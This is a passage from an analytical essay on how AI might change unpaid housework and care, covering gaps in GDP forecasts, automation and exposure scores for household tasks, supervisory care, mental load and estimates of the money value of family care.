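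Other recent models leave out unpaid work. In *GATE* (2025), a model of growth under AI automation, output goes either to consumption or to investment, for instance in computing hardware. A representative household gets utility from consumption over time but does not produce meals or care. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) has a market sector and a public-service sector, and holds the total amount of labour fixed. Workers can therefore move between a private firm and a public hospital, but not from unpaid care into either sector.

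None of these models lets AI raise productivity at home and then follows the effect through to GDP. The forecasts therefore contain no estimate, large or small, of how much changes at home would alter their results.

### Could time saved at home raise GDP?

In *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026) argues that discussions of AI's economic impact have a "blind spot" for unpaid activity, which leaves forecasts incomplete. GDP excludes unpaid housework by definition, so a GDP forecast can reasonably exclude it too. But the forecast should still account for AI's use at home if that use changes how much paid work people do or how many services they buy.

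Household technology has affected paid work before. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) point out in *AI, household time, and productivity* that washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators let people, mainly women, take more leisure and work outside the home. They add that women's move into paid jobs helped raise measured productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be today. In the 2025 US diaries, people average about 2.6 hours a day of housework and care and 3.3 hours of paid work, including job search and commuting. If AI cut the unpaid hours by 5%, or eight minutes a day, and people spent a quarter of that time on paid work, paid hours would rise by two minutes a day, or about 1%. If labour earns around 60% of national income, GDP would rise by about 0.6%, nearly as much as the entire productivity gain Acemoglu forecasts.

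The 5% and the quarter are invented figures, and the quarter looks too high. Blank and Schubert find that the time people save with generative AI at home becomes leisure. If all of that time becomes leisure, it has no effect on GDP through paid work, and forecasters can ignore it without making their GDP forecasts less accurate. AI could even reduce paid work, for example if a tutoring app made an afternoon at home with a child more worthwhile and a parent cut her hours.

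Averages may also hide the people for whom this matters most, such as a daughter who went part-time to care for her father. But most of that care is physical, so a chatbot can't do it. It would take robots to free most of her time, and Filippucci and colleagues leave robots out of their forecast because it is uncertain how soon AI will improve them.

The forecasts could include a change in paid hours if anyone had a good estimate of it. Filippucci and colleagues assume that the share of the population in work stays constant. *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), by economists at Goldman Sachs, splits potential growth into productivity and the size of the labour force, and projects that the labour force will contribute about 0.3 percentage points a year. A 1% rise in paid hours spread over ten years would add 0.1 percentage points a year to that. *Can AI restore fiscal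 sustainability in the US?*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, already includes shifts in labour force participation among the ways AI could affect the federal budget.

### Could AI at home replace services that people buy?

Coyle gives the example of a British family whose parent has died. A local lawyer might charge £12,000 to obtain probate (the legal authority to deal with the estate) and administer the estate. Language models can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free.

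What happens to GDP depends on who uses the AI. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that AI lets the law firm cut its price to £9,000, or lets the family do the whole job alone. Either way the family spends what it saves on other things, and the lawyers whose time this frees find equally productive work. At the original prices:

| | Probate sold | Other things sold | Real GDP | Everything the family gets |
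|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £12,000 | £0 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Law firm uses AI | £12,000 | £3,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Family uses a free chatbot | £0 | £12,000 | £12,000 | £24,000, less the value of its own time |

GDP grows when a law firm uses AI to do a family's legal work and stays the same when the family uses AI to do that work itself, although the family probably gains more the second way. Forecasts based on Hulten's theorem assume that the savings from AI always occur inside firms, so they overestimate GDP to the extent that customers do the work themselves.

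The size of the overestimate depends mainly on whether the lawyers find other work. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. If households took over a tenth of those tasks and the displaced workers all found equally productive jobs, the gain would fall from 0.66% to about 0.6%. If none of them found work, GDP would also lose the 0.46% that those tasks are worth, which would cancel most of the gain. Ten years is long enough for most people to find another job, so the true figure should be closer to 0.6%.

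A tenth is only a guess, and the share could be higher. Coyle and colleagues count eight kinds of service that households could provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services. These grew from about 11% of US jobs outside farming in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. Families could therefore take back a lot of work, but most of these jobs are physical. In Arnon's figures, AI could automate 18.1% of tasks in food preparation and serving and 15.5% in healthcare support, compared with 47.5% in legal work. Services such as probate, tax returns and tutoring are therefore the most likely to move into the home, and most of them fall outside the eight categories.

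Using AI at home may increase spending on some services. Coyle expects free tools to widen access to professional help and increase demand for products that go with it. A family that would never have paid a lawyer £12,000 might now sort out the papers with a chatbot and pay a lawyer £300 to check them. GDP would rise by £300 if the family would otherwise have saved the money.

### When people read the forecasts as measures of welfare

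So far, leaving out unpaid work at home seems to cause modest error in GDP forecasts, probably smaller than the disagreement about how many paid tasks AI will affect. It matters much more for estimates of how much better off people will be.

Some forecasters connect their measures to living standards or welfare. Arnon writes that the effect on the level of TFP is "what matters for living standards". Filippucci and colleagues call real income per head the relevant measure of welfare "in an international context". They use it for a narrow purpose, which is to include the gain a country can get from cheaper imports even if its own productivity hardly changes. GDP leaves that gain out. But real income still covers only what people can buy. If AI saves a mother an hour a day and she spends it asleep, her real income doesn't change.

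Economists accept that AI could affect GDP and welfare differently. Filippucci and colleagues cite Acemoglu's point that AI may create "bad" tasks, such as designing manipulative algorithms, which add to GDP but leave people worse off. Counting household work would also correct GDP as a measure of welfare, but in the opposite direction, by adding a benefit that GDP leaves out.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) finds almost no correlation between the time workers save with AI and changes in their output, because workers mostly take the saved time as leisure on the job. A forecast that assumes every hour saved at work goes into extra production would overstate GDP and still leave out the value of the leisure. Blank and Schubert find that people also turn time saved at home into leisure, so GDP could be a poor guide to the benefits of AI both at work and at home.

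To estimate the missing benefit, economists need an exposure score for housework, which measures how much of the work at home AI could speed up.

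## How exposed is housework when it is scored the way jobs are?

Two studies from 2023 scored housework and unpaid care activity by activity, much as economists score jobs. One estimated that automation could save 50% to 60% of the time people spend on this work. In the other, a panel of experts put the share at 39% within ten years. Both rest on judgements from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and both count robots as well as software.

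These studies use automation scores, which estimate from 0 to 1 how far an activity could be automated. Exposure is a looser test, because a task counts as exposed if AI speeds it up enough, even if a person still does it. For example, meal planning is exposed but not automated if a parent still does it but a chatbot makes it much faster.

### Borrowing scores from paid jobs

*The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) uses weekday diaries from 7,147 people aged 20 to 59 in the UK (2014–15) and Japan (2016). It sorts their unpaid work into 19 activities, matches each activity to one or more similar paid jobs, and gives it the average automation score of those jobs.

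The scores came from three sources. For the best known, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 American occupations could be fully automated. They trained an algorithm on the answers and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. They concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. The Nomura Research Institute in Japan later applied the same method to 601 Japanese occupations. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also started from Frey and Osborne's scores, but estimated what share of each occupation's tasks could be automated in England.

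Some of the 19 activities, with their matched jobs and scores, are:

| Unpaid activity | Matched paid jobs | Frey and Osborne | Nomura | ONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooks, bakers, pastry chefs | 0.800 | 0.458 | 0.617 |
| Cleaning | Janitors and cleaners | 0.660 | 0.995 | 0.681 |
| Laundry and ironing | Launderers, dry cleaners, pressers | 0.760 | 0.889 | 0.662 |
| Making and mending clothes | Sewers, sewing machinists, dressmakers | 0.940 | 0.553 | 0.623 |
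| Household management; shopping | Maids, janitors and cleaners | 0.660 | 0.827 | 0.681 |
| Physical care of a child | Childcare workers, childminders | 0.084 | 0.003 | 0.558 |
| Escorting a child | Taxi drivers, janitors and cleaners, maids | 0.775 | 0.890 | 0.658 |
| Care for an adult | Medical assistants, care workers, home helpers and others | 0.520 | 0.060 | 0.538 |

To estimate how long each activity would take after automation, Hertog and colleagues used one formula:

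time left = diary time × (1 − automation score)

If a father spends 60 minutes bathing, dressing and feeding his daughter, Frey and Osborne's score would leave him about 55 minutes of that work (60 × (1 − 0.084)), and the ONS score would leave about 27 (60 × (1 − 0.558)). Nomura's score would save him only a few seconds.

The British and American figures differ so much because the researchers used different methods. Frey and Osborne's panel labelled childcare workers "not computerisable" by hand, so the 0.084 score largely reflects that one judgement. The ONS scores come from a regression on workers' tasks and characteristics, which tends to pull scores towards the middle and puts nearly every unpaid activity between 50% and 70%. The same bunching may help explain why the ONS method found only 7.4% of people in England in jobs at high risk of automation.

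### How much time the formula saves

The formula implies that unpaid work on a weekday would fall by 50% to 60% in both Japan and the UK, whichever set of scores Hertog and colleagues use. Women would save more hours than men because they do most of this work, about 80% in Japan and 65% in the UK.

| Adults aged 20–59 | Average unpaid work on a weekday | Time saved by those who do any |
|---|---|---|
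| Women in Japan | 292 minutes | About 3.5 hours |
| Women in the UK | 290 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Men in the UK | 141 minutes | About 1.5 hours |
| Men in Japan | 53 minutes | Just under 1 hour |

The first column includes everyone, but the second leaves out people who did no unpaid work. This is why Japanese men can average 53 minutes of unpaid work in the first column and save nearly an hour in the second.

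A rough calculation shows where the 50% to 60% comes from. Women in both countries spend about three-quarters of their unpaid time on activities other than childcare, and Frey and Osborne's scores for most of those are around 0.7. Childcare scores about 0.1, so the weighted average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.55.

Hertog and colleagues then estimated how many people could use the time saved to take a job. They looked at adults who were neither studying nor in the labour force and who did unpaid work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on weekdays. Anyone with more than eight free hours in that period after automation counted as a potential full-time worker, and anyone with between four and eight as a potential part-time worker. On this basis, as many as 9.3% of Japanese women and 5.8% of British women could take up paid work, most of them part-time.

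They call this an upper bound, for two main reasons. People stay out of paid work for many reasons besides housework, so a free afternoon won't necessarily lead to a job. The scores are also probably too high for homes, because businesses can spread the cost of a machine over far more work. The rule for allocating the saved time is also generous. It frees noon to 4 p.m. first, then the morning, then the early evening, which gives each person the best chance of a free block in the working day.

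The estimate also depends on the choice of childcare score. In Japan, 2% to 4% of women in their twenties and thirties become potential part-time workers under the Frey and Osborne and Nomura scores, compared with 4% to 9% under the ONS scores.

### Do job scores work for household chores?

Frey and Osborne estimate a 0.66 probability that the whole occupation of janitors and cleaners can be automated. Hertog and colleagues treat this as a 66% saving in cleaning time. They argue that the two measures converge when people do many activities and none dominates. If ten chores of equal length each have a 60% chance of being automated, about six should be, saving about 60% of the time.

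This is reasonable for an average but a poor guide to any single chore, because a 66% chance that cleaning disappears leaves a 34% chance that it takes as long as ever. The argument also leaves out partial help. A low probability that machines can replace a childcare worker doesn't show whether a better baby monitor would save a parent ten minutes. Finally, four of the 19 activities (shopping, using services, household management and "other housework") are given the same score, taken from janitors and maids, so an error in that score affects all four.

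Hertog and colleagues report that the three sets of scores give similar totals, because the differences between activities largely cancel out. But they cancel out only for an average mix of chores. Consider an invented mother with five hours of unpaid work in a day:

| Activity | Minutes in diary | Saved: Frey and Osborne | Saved: Nomura | Saved: ONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 90 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
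| Cleaning | 50 | 33 | 50 | 34 |
| Grocery shopping | 40 | 26 | 33 | 27 |
| Childcare | 120 | 10 | 0 | 67 |
| Total | 300 | 141 | 124 | 184 |

She would save 41% of her time under Nomura's scores and 61% under the ONS scores. The agreement between the totals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Nomura and the ONS both built on Frey and Osborne's work.

Matching chores to jobs causes another problem. Hertog and colleagues took most of their matches from a Japanese government study that estimated the monetary value of unpaid work. That study needed a plausible hourly wage for each activity, and a cleaner's wage is defensible for general help at home. But an automation score needs a job with similar tasks, and a cleaner's job doesn't include tasks such as booking dental appointments or comparing insurance policies.

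*The Future of Employment* contains jobs that look closer to household management, and they give very different answers:

| Job matched to household management | Score | Minutes left from an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and cleaners | 0.66 | 20 |
| Concierges | 0.21 | 47 |
| Event planners | 0.037 | 58 |
| Farm and home management advisers | 0.0075 | 60 |

Choosing a closer occupational match would not necessarily give a better estimate. In 2013 or earlier, researchers labelled event planners and concierges as impossible to computerise, but chatbots are now good at planning. A score of 0.66 may be closer to the truth today, even though it comes from a cleaning occupation.

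The exposure score for cooking also depends on which occupation it is matched to. Hertog and colleagues matched it to cooks, bakers and pastry chefs, which gave it a score of 0.80, but Frey and Osborne score chefs and head cooks at 0.10. A parent who heats up fish fingers resembles a fast-food cook, while one who improvises dinner from what is left in the fridge is more like a chef. If the score is the share of time saved, an hour of cooking shrinks to 12 minutes at 0.80 and to 54 minutes at 0.10.

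Scale matters most for chores that firms do in bulk. Of the chores, mending clothes has the highest Frey and Osborne score, 0.94, because the matched jobs include sewing machinists, who may sew the same seam hundreds of times a day, while a family might have one torn pocket to mend. Scale also affects what a machine costs per use. In an invented example, a sheet-folding machine costs $50,000 and lasts five years. A hotel that washes 500 sheets a day would pay about 5 cents a sheet, while a family that washes four a week would pay $48.

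Some households, however, could save more time than the scores imply. The scores estimate how far automation could go beyond what is already typical in a job, and many homes have less equipment than a business. Only 25% of Japanese households owned a dishwasher in 2014, so some of the others could save time with a machine that restaurants have used for decades.

Hertog and colleagues count secondary activities as well as main ones, which also inflates the savings. An hour of ironing while minding a toddler counts as two hours of unpaid work. With Frey and Osborne's scores, the formula saves 46 minutes of ironing and 5 of childcare, or 51 in total. But the parent still has to be there for the other 55 minutes of childcare, and so is free to leave the house for only about five.

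Finally, the formula assumes that every household adopts the technology, whatever it costs. Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026), in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, tested this with a home-cooking robot. They asked 4,951 married people to choose between the robot, a paid service, their spouse and cooking alone in hypothetical scenarios with different prices and time savings. They estimate that 22% to 29% would use the robot without a subsidy, and that a subsidy covering two-thirds of the price would persuade only 2% more. If a quarter of households had a robot that did 80% of their cooking, average cooking time would fall by 20%.

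### What experts forecast for household tasks

In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, part of the same British and Japanese project, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead asked experts about the chores themselves. They objected to Frey and Osborne's method because a small group of machine-learning researchers had produced the original labels, and later studies had reused them as if they were facts.

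They recruited 65 AI experts from universities, corporate research and business in the UK and Japan, and sought similar numbers of women and men. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give forecasts separately, see what the others said without knowing who said it, and can then change their minds. It ran from September 2020 to June 2021 in three rounds:

1. Ten of the experts helped the researchers settle on a list of 17 tasks and the wording of the questions.
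2. All 65 estimated what percentage of the time people currently spend on each task could be automated in five and ten years. Those with the highest and lowest answers explained their reasoning in writing.
3. Everyone saw the summary results and the anonymous explanations, and 57 of the 65 revised at least some of their answers.

On average, the experts expected that 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year average was 44% for housework and 28% for care. *Data and Methods*, a later guide to the project's data, gives 2026 and 2031 as the target years for the two forecasts.

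| Task | Automatable by 2026 | Automatable by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Dishwashing | 33% | 47% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Escorting a child | 14% | 24% |
| Playing or talking with a child | 15% | 22% |
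| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

The experts' answers avoid some of the odd results of job matching. They put mending clothes at 29%, compared with 94% under job matching, and escorting a child at 24%, compared with 78%. They also distinguished teaching a child from washing and feeding one, which Hertog and colleagues had given the same score by matching them all to childcare workers.

The 39% is a simple average of 17 tasks, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. Weighting the answers by time better shows how much time one person would save. The invented mother above spends 80 of her 120 minutes of childcare on physical care and 40 on play. Under the experts' ten-year forecasts, she would save 114 minutes, or 38% of her day's unpaid work.

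The experts also worked with a very broad definition of automation, which covered any use of AI technology. Their instructions were to consider only technical feasibility, but many also considered cost, privacy and whether people would accept the technology, especially for care. The scores therefore partly reflect what the experts expected society to allow.

### Differences between the experts

Individual experts disagreed widely. The most pessimistic thought that 9% of the time could be automated within ten years, averaged across all tasks, and the most optimistic thought 72%. Their answers varied with country, sex and profession:

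| Average forecast | UK women | UK men | Japanese women | Japanese men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 28% | 34% | 26% | 22% |
| Within ten years | 38% | 46% | 38% | 35% |

British experts were more optimistic than Japanese experts, with ten-year forecasts of 42% and 36% respectively. Women's and men's forecasts did not differ significantly across the whole panel, but British men were significantly more optimistic than British women, while Japanese men were slightly less optimistic than Japanese women. Corporate researchers gave lower forecasts (35%) than academics (40%) or people in business (42%).

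Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that the Japanese men were pessimistic because men who do little housework see less demand for machines that do it. In Japan's 2016 time-use survey, only 52% of men aged 20 to 59 reported any domestic work, compared with 88% in a British survey. In a follow-up based on interviews and time-use data, Nagase, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024) also point to Japan's division of labour at home and the kind of smart technology its researchers develop, but they describe this as speculation.

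The numbers only modestly support that account. Japanese men's ten-year forecasts were just two points below Japanese women's, while British men's were about eight points above everyone else's. The 65 experts were split into four groups of only about 16 people each, and the researchers did not choose them at random. The results show more clearly that a forecast depends on who makes it. A panel of British men would have put the average at 46%, and a panel of Japanese men at 35%.

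The experts' forecasts, like the borrowed scores, assume that households will use any technology that works. To adjust for this, the researchers later asked 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in the UK whether they would use automation for each task. They then multiplied the experts' scores by the share of people who said yes, as *Data and Methods* describes. If experts put cooking at 46% and half of a group would use the technology, the adjusted score for that group is 23%.

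### Did the five-year forecast come true?

Nobody has checked the 2026 forecast task by task, but more recent evidence suggests that it was too high for physical chores. The experts expected machines to be able to take over about a third of the time spent on cleaning and dishwashing by now. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots still failed at roughly 88% of household tasks. That figure doesn't directly measure how much time machines could take over, because robots can fail at most tasks and still do a few well, such as vacuuming.

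The experts' forecast may have been about right, or even too low, for chores that people can do online. Blank, Schubert and Zhang estimate that generative AI makes people who adopt it 76% to 176% more efficient at productive online tasks at home, which means the same task takes 43% to 64% less time. The experts forecast time savings of 37% for using services and 45% for grocery shopping. But Blank and colleagues infer the gain from browsing behaviour, and shopping in person involves more than browsing.

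### Scores for today's AI

A recent figure from Google seems to contradict the older studies. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) sorted people's conversations with Google's AI products into ATUS categories. They report in a footnote that a custom classifier judged roughly 82% of the survey's detailed activities not automatable with current capabilities.

The 82% can be consistent with a saving of 50% to 60% because the two figures measure different things. Hertog and colleagues estimated the share of unpaid work hours that automation, including robots, could save over a decade or two. The 82% is the share of the 456 ATUS activity codes that AI can't automate today, and each code counts once. Interior cleaning, which takes the average American about 20 minutes a day, has the same weight as travel for household management, which most people rarely record.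 If the automatable 18% of codes covered half of the hours, AI could automate half of people's time even with 82% of activities out of its reach.

The codes also cover the whole day, including activities nobody can delegate, such as eating dinner and watching a film. A classifier would probably call these non-automatable however good AI became. The figure for unpaid work alone could be higher or lower than 82%. The footnote does not define "automatable", and the answer may depend on the model used. For jobs, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 when three leading models scored the same tasks.

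Iscenko and colleagues declined to use Hertog and colleagues' estimate of 50% to 60% household time savings because it includes robots. They assumed savings of 0.5% to 5%, from AI that helps people plan and research their chores. Americans spend about 17.8 hours a week on the household work in their calculation, so they would save 5 to 53 minutes a week under this assumption, compared with 9 to 11 hours under Hertog and colleagues' estimate.

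Other recent studies also score household activities, but each measures something narrower or different:

- PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026), a consultancy report sponsored by Meta, estimates that AI assistants could cut the time spent on the activities they support by 18% to 42%. It works from 20 examples, such as an assistant that proposes a weekly meal plan and shopping list. The range applies only to supported activities, so it can't be compared directly with a saving on all unpaid work.
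- Blank and colleagues build an exposure measure for households from the websites that people visited before ChatGPT, which leaves out everything people do away from a screen.
- *Why Automate This?* (2025) links ATUS activities to how much people want robots to do them, which is a measure of demand and not of what robots can do.

None of these gives every unpaid activity an exposure score on the scale that researchers now use for jobs. Combining Hertog and colleagues' approach with the ILO's scores for generative AI gives a rough version. For the invented mother's day, using the housekeepers' score for shopping, the estimated savings are 16 minutes of cooking (score 0.18), 7 of cleaning (0.14), 8 of shopping (0.20) and 23 of childcare (0.19). The total is 54 minutes, or 18% of her unpaid work, compared with 47% using Frey and Osborne's scores.

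The calculation also takes the shortcut of treating a score as a share of time, although the ILO's raters judged the potential for automation, not minutes. It still shows how much of the older estimates depended on robots. Frey and Osborne's scores for cooking and cleaning are more than four times as high as the newer ones, while their score for childcare is less than half as high. With the newer scores, childcare goes from the smallest source of time savings in the mother's day to the largest, although the older scores disagreed most about childcare.

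## Can care be scored as a set of tasks?

Care can be scored as a set of tasks only in part. Published automation scores for the physical care of a child run from 0.003 to 0.558, and better data might narrow that range. But any score depends on the assumptions that care divides into tasks, that someone or something else can take over a task without loss, and that people are better off with the time this frees. These assumptions are reasonable for filling in an insurance form but much less so for staying within earshot of a toddler, which takes up more of a parent's day than feeding, bathing and reading combined.

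### Time on call

A father who cooks while his daughter plays in the next room is doing one task, but he also can't leave the house because he is looking after her. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2025 American adults living with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of this supervisory care, most often during leisure (1.9 hours) or household activities (1.2 hours). Adults with a child under six averaged 2.4 hours of active care, such as feeding or reading to the child, on a weekday and 2.0 hours on a weekend day. They averaged another 4.2 hours of supervisory care on a weekday and 7.7 on a weekend day.

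Time on call also seems to limit paid work more than active care does. *The Temporal Demands of Parental Child Care*, an analysis of American time diaries from 2004 to 2019, finds that supervisory time is 2.9 times active care time and is more strongly associated with fewer paid hours for mothers. A likely reason is that a parent can read to a child after work, but someone has to be there when school ends.

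Exposure researchers add up the share of each task that AI could do, but saving time on tasks doesn't necessarily shorten the time a carer must be on call. Suppose a daughter stays at her father's flat from one to five in the afternoon because it isn't safe to leave him alone. She spends 10 minutes on his medicines, 30 on lunch and 30 on three trips to the toilet, and reads in the next room for the rest. If an AI dispenser took over the medicines and a kitchen robot halved the work of lunch, she would save 25 of her 70 minutes of tasks, or 36%. She still couldn't go home before five, because nobody knows when he will next need the toilet. If a neighbour stayed with him instead, she would have all four hours free.

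Technology can also loosen the constraint without taking over a task. With a baby monitor, a parent can work in the garden but not go to the supermarket. A sensor that reliably detected falls might let the daughter wait in her own flat five minutes away. She would be much freer, but she would spend the same number of minutes on tasks, so the benefit wouldn't appear in a task score.

Revaluing Care's *Responsibility Time* argues for treating supervisory care as a responsibility instead of a "secondary activity", because people organise their activities and schedules around it. Being on call also brings short, sometimes constant interruptions, which are hard to measure. A parent who answers work emails while minding a toddler may record an hour of paid work but get half an hour's worth done.

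### Planning and remembering

Care also takes thought. Someone has to notice that a child has outgrown her shoes, remember the dentist appointment and decide who will collect the children from school. Researchers call this work, and the worry that comes with it, the mental load. Time diaries capture only some of it. People can report the time they sit down to plan a week of meals, but if they do the planning while driving to work, they report a commute.

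To fill this gap, Barigozzi, Biroli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Time*, surveyed 415 couples with children under 11 in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. Both partners kept diaries for a weekday and a weekend day and said who organised the household and the children's activities. Among those with jobs, 41% of women and 10% of men said they thought about household organisation "very often" or "always" while at work, during hours that a diary records as paid work. For organising the children's activities, the figures were 47% and 14%.

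Partners often disagreed about who was the main organiser of household activities. About 55% of women said they were, but only 43% of men said their partner was. Partners' answers differed in 36% of couples, and in three-quarters of those the woman reported more responsibility than her partner attributed to her. This makes it hard to establish an agreed number of hours for the mental load by asking people about it.

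Planning can still go on a task list. *Cognitive household labor*, a study of mothers of young children, separates planning from execution in 30 household tasks. For grocery shopping, planning means checking the cupboards, choosing the week's meals and writing the list, and execution means going to the store. Generative AI is much better suited to the planning. If researchers scored the two separately, planning might be among the most exposed work in the home.

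Other parts of the mental load would be harder to hand over. *Mental load in women and mothers* lists six aspects that researchers identified from interviews with mothers. One is remembering, much of which an assistant with access to the family's calendar could do. The list also includes forming attitudes and intentions about parenting, and regulating oneself and others. A chatbot can advise a parent on these, but the parent still has to do them.

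Even for the parts of care that AI could do, a score is of little use without hours to weight it by. The Psychologist notes that people can time physical chores, but that cognitive labour is difficult to measure over time. If an index scored meal planning at 0.8 and weighted it by the minutes recorded in time diaries, meal planning would have very little influence on the total.

### Two estimates of a trillion dollars

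Researchers who value care in money have to decide how much an hour on call is worth. In *Unseen Efforts*, a working paper from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, an American think tank, Ahmed and Hegewisch (2026) used the 2024 ATUS diaries to measure direct care of anyone and supervisory care, which is time spent responsible for a child under 13 or an adult aged 65 or over while doing something else. Women averaged 0.8 hours a day of direct care and 1.7 hours of supervisory care, and men averaged 0.5 and 1.1. Supervision therefore made up more than two-thirds of total care time for both women and men.

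Ahmed and Hegewisch count an hour of direct care in full and an hour of supervisory care as half an hour, because the carer's attention is divided. This gives about 144 billion hours a year. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25, these hours are worth $1 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP. At $16.10, midway between the median pay of childcare workers and that of home health and personal care aides, they are worth $2.3 trillion. At $17, a proposed federal minimum wage, they are worth $2.4 trillion.

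The half weight follows earlier research on overlapping activities, but it is a convention, and the total depends heavily on it. The rows for no weight and full weight below apply the same daily averages to the same population:

| Weight on supervisory care | Hours a year | Value at $7.25 | Value at $16.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 billion | $0.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Half | 144 billion | $1.0 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
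| Full | 211 billion | $1.5 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

At the same wage, counting supervision in full makes care worth three times as much as leaving it out. No single weight suits every purpose. For the daughter's afternoon, half weight might be a fair measure of her effort, but full weight is right for measuring the paid work she can't do.

AARP arrives at almost the same total for 2024, $1.01 trillion, for care of adults alone. The two estimates agree only by coincidence:

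| | Ahmed and Hegewisch, lowest estimate | AARP |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving care | Children and adults | Adults |
| Source of hours | Diaries covering one day | Survey of caregivers |
| Hours in 2024 | 144 billion | 49.5 billion |
| Value of an hour | $7.25 | $20.41 |
| Total | $1.0 trillion | $1.01 trillion |

Ahmed and Hegewisch count almost three times as many hours as AARP but value each at the minimum wage, which is just over a third of AARP's rate. Their hours would be worth $2.9 trillion at AARP's rate, and AARP's hours would be worth about $360 billion at the minimum wage.

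The hours differ mainly because most supervisory care is for children. AARP's survey also includes help for adults under 65 with disabilities, for whom ATUS diaries capture direct care but not supervision. Some caregivers are effectively on duty around the clock, including a 57-year-old woman in AARP's *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care* who looks after her 93-year-old mother. She might report all of that time to AARP as care, while a diary would show cooking, television and some care.

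The hourly rate also changes over time. AARP raised its rate from $16.59 in its previous report to $20.41, and attributes the increase to the cost of home care, higher pay for care workers and increases in minimum wages. The estimated value of family care would have risen by 23% even if families had provided the same hours of care.

In *What Care Produces*, the economist Nancy Folbre points out that any such rate is circular. Families supply so much free care that they reduce demand for paid carers, which lowers the wage statisticians use to value what families do. If relatives stopped, paid carers' wages would probably rise and unpaid care would be valued more highly. Folbre also reports that an earlier analysis almost doubled the estimated contribution of unpaid work to GDP in 2010 by counting supervisory responsibility and changing some other valuation assumptions.

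### Does it matter who gives the care?

Valuing an hour of family care at an aide's wage assumes that an aide is a perfect substitute for a relative, which Folbre calls "far-fetched". Paid help makes life easier for relatives who care for someone over many years, but it can't fully replace them. Children who move between temporary homes or unstable foster placements often suffer lasting harm, and personal attachments help keep adults healthy too. Ahmed and Hegewisch use an aide's wage but accept that market prices may never fully capture the emotional side of care.

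Folbre's argument combines two claims with different implications for AI. One is that family members have skills specific to the person they look after. AARP describes a mother in Oregon who has cared for her daughter, who has intellectual disabilities, for more than two decades. She knows her daughter's way of communicating, monitors her meals and coordinates several medicines and therapies. A new aide would do this worse at first but could learn much of it over time. Perhaps an AI system could too, if it had enough records of what the daughter's sounds and gestures mean.

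The other claim is that some care depends on attachment to a particular person. A child who wants her father to read to her at bedtime would not be satisfied by a substitute, however skilled, so AI could not provide this part of care even if it could do everything else.

A good reply to Folbre is that much of what carers do has little to do with attachment. According to AARP, 57% of people who care for adults give high-intensity care, which means more hours of help with tasks such as bathing and dressing, as well as nursing tasks such as wound care and injections. Others coordinate medical and social services, which involves many phone calls and forms. The Medicare Rights Center, an American advocacy group, notes that over half of family caregivers do tasks that health professionals typically handle, including work with catheters and feeding tubes, and only 22% have had any training. A nurse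 would probably do these tasks better than a relative, so handing them over could improve the care.

I find this reply convincing for the forms and the feeding tubes, but less so for tasks that combine both kinds of care. When a daughter spends half an hour helping her father wash, they may also talk. If a machine washed him, he would lose nothing as long as she stayed to talk, but he would lose the conversation if she used the time to answer emails. A score for "bathing" does not distinguish between these two cases.

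The mixture also affects which score to use. The International Labour Organization's index gives home-based personal care workers a score of 0.25 for exposure to generative AI. The same score could be too high for the parts of family care in which the relationship matters, since a task counts as exposed only if quality doesn't fall. It could also be too low overall, because relatives often handle insurance, appointments and prescriptions that a visiting aide never sees. Researchers could deal with both problems by scoring a list of what family carers do instead of a paid carer's list.

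### Do carers want the time back?

People often value the time they spend on care for its own sake. In *How Parents Fare*, Musick, Meier and Flood (2016) used ratings from the ATUS Well-Being Module and found that parents reported greater well-being in activities with their children than in those without them. But mothers were less happy, more stressed and more tired than fathers during time with children, partly because mothers and fathers did different things with them.

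The Italian couples' answers also suggest that people find the running of a household more tiring than responsibility for the people in it. Barigozzi and colleagues asked them to rate responsibility and fatigue from 0 to 100:

| | Women: responsibility | Women: fatigue | Men: responsibility | Men: fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's well-being | 86 | 58 | 83 | 51 |
| Carrying out daily activities | 80 | 64 | 73 | 57 |

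Both women and men felt more responsible for their children's well-being than for daily activities, but found the daily activities more tiring. This fits the idea that parents would gain most from handing over chores and least from handing over time with their children. The ratings come from one region and don't cover care of elderly parents, which may feel very different. *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* (Cooper, 2026) cites an AARP survey in which four in ten people caring for adults said they rarely or never felt relaxed.

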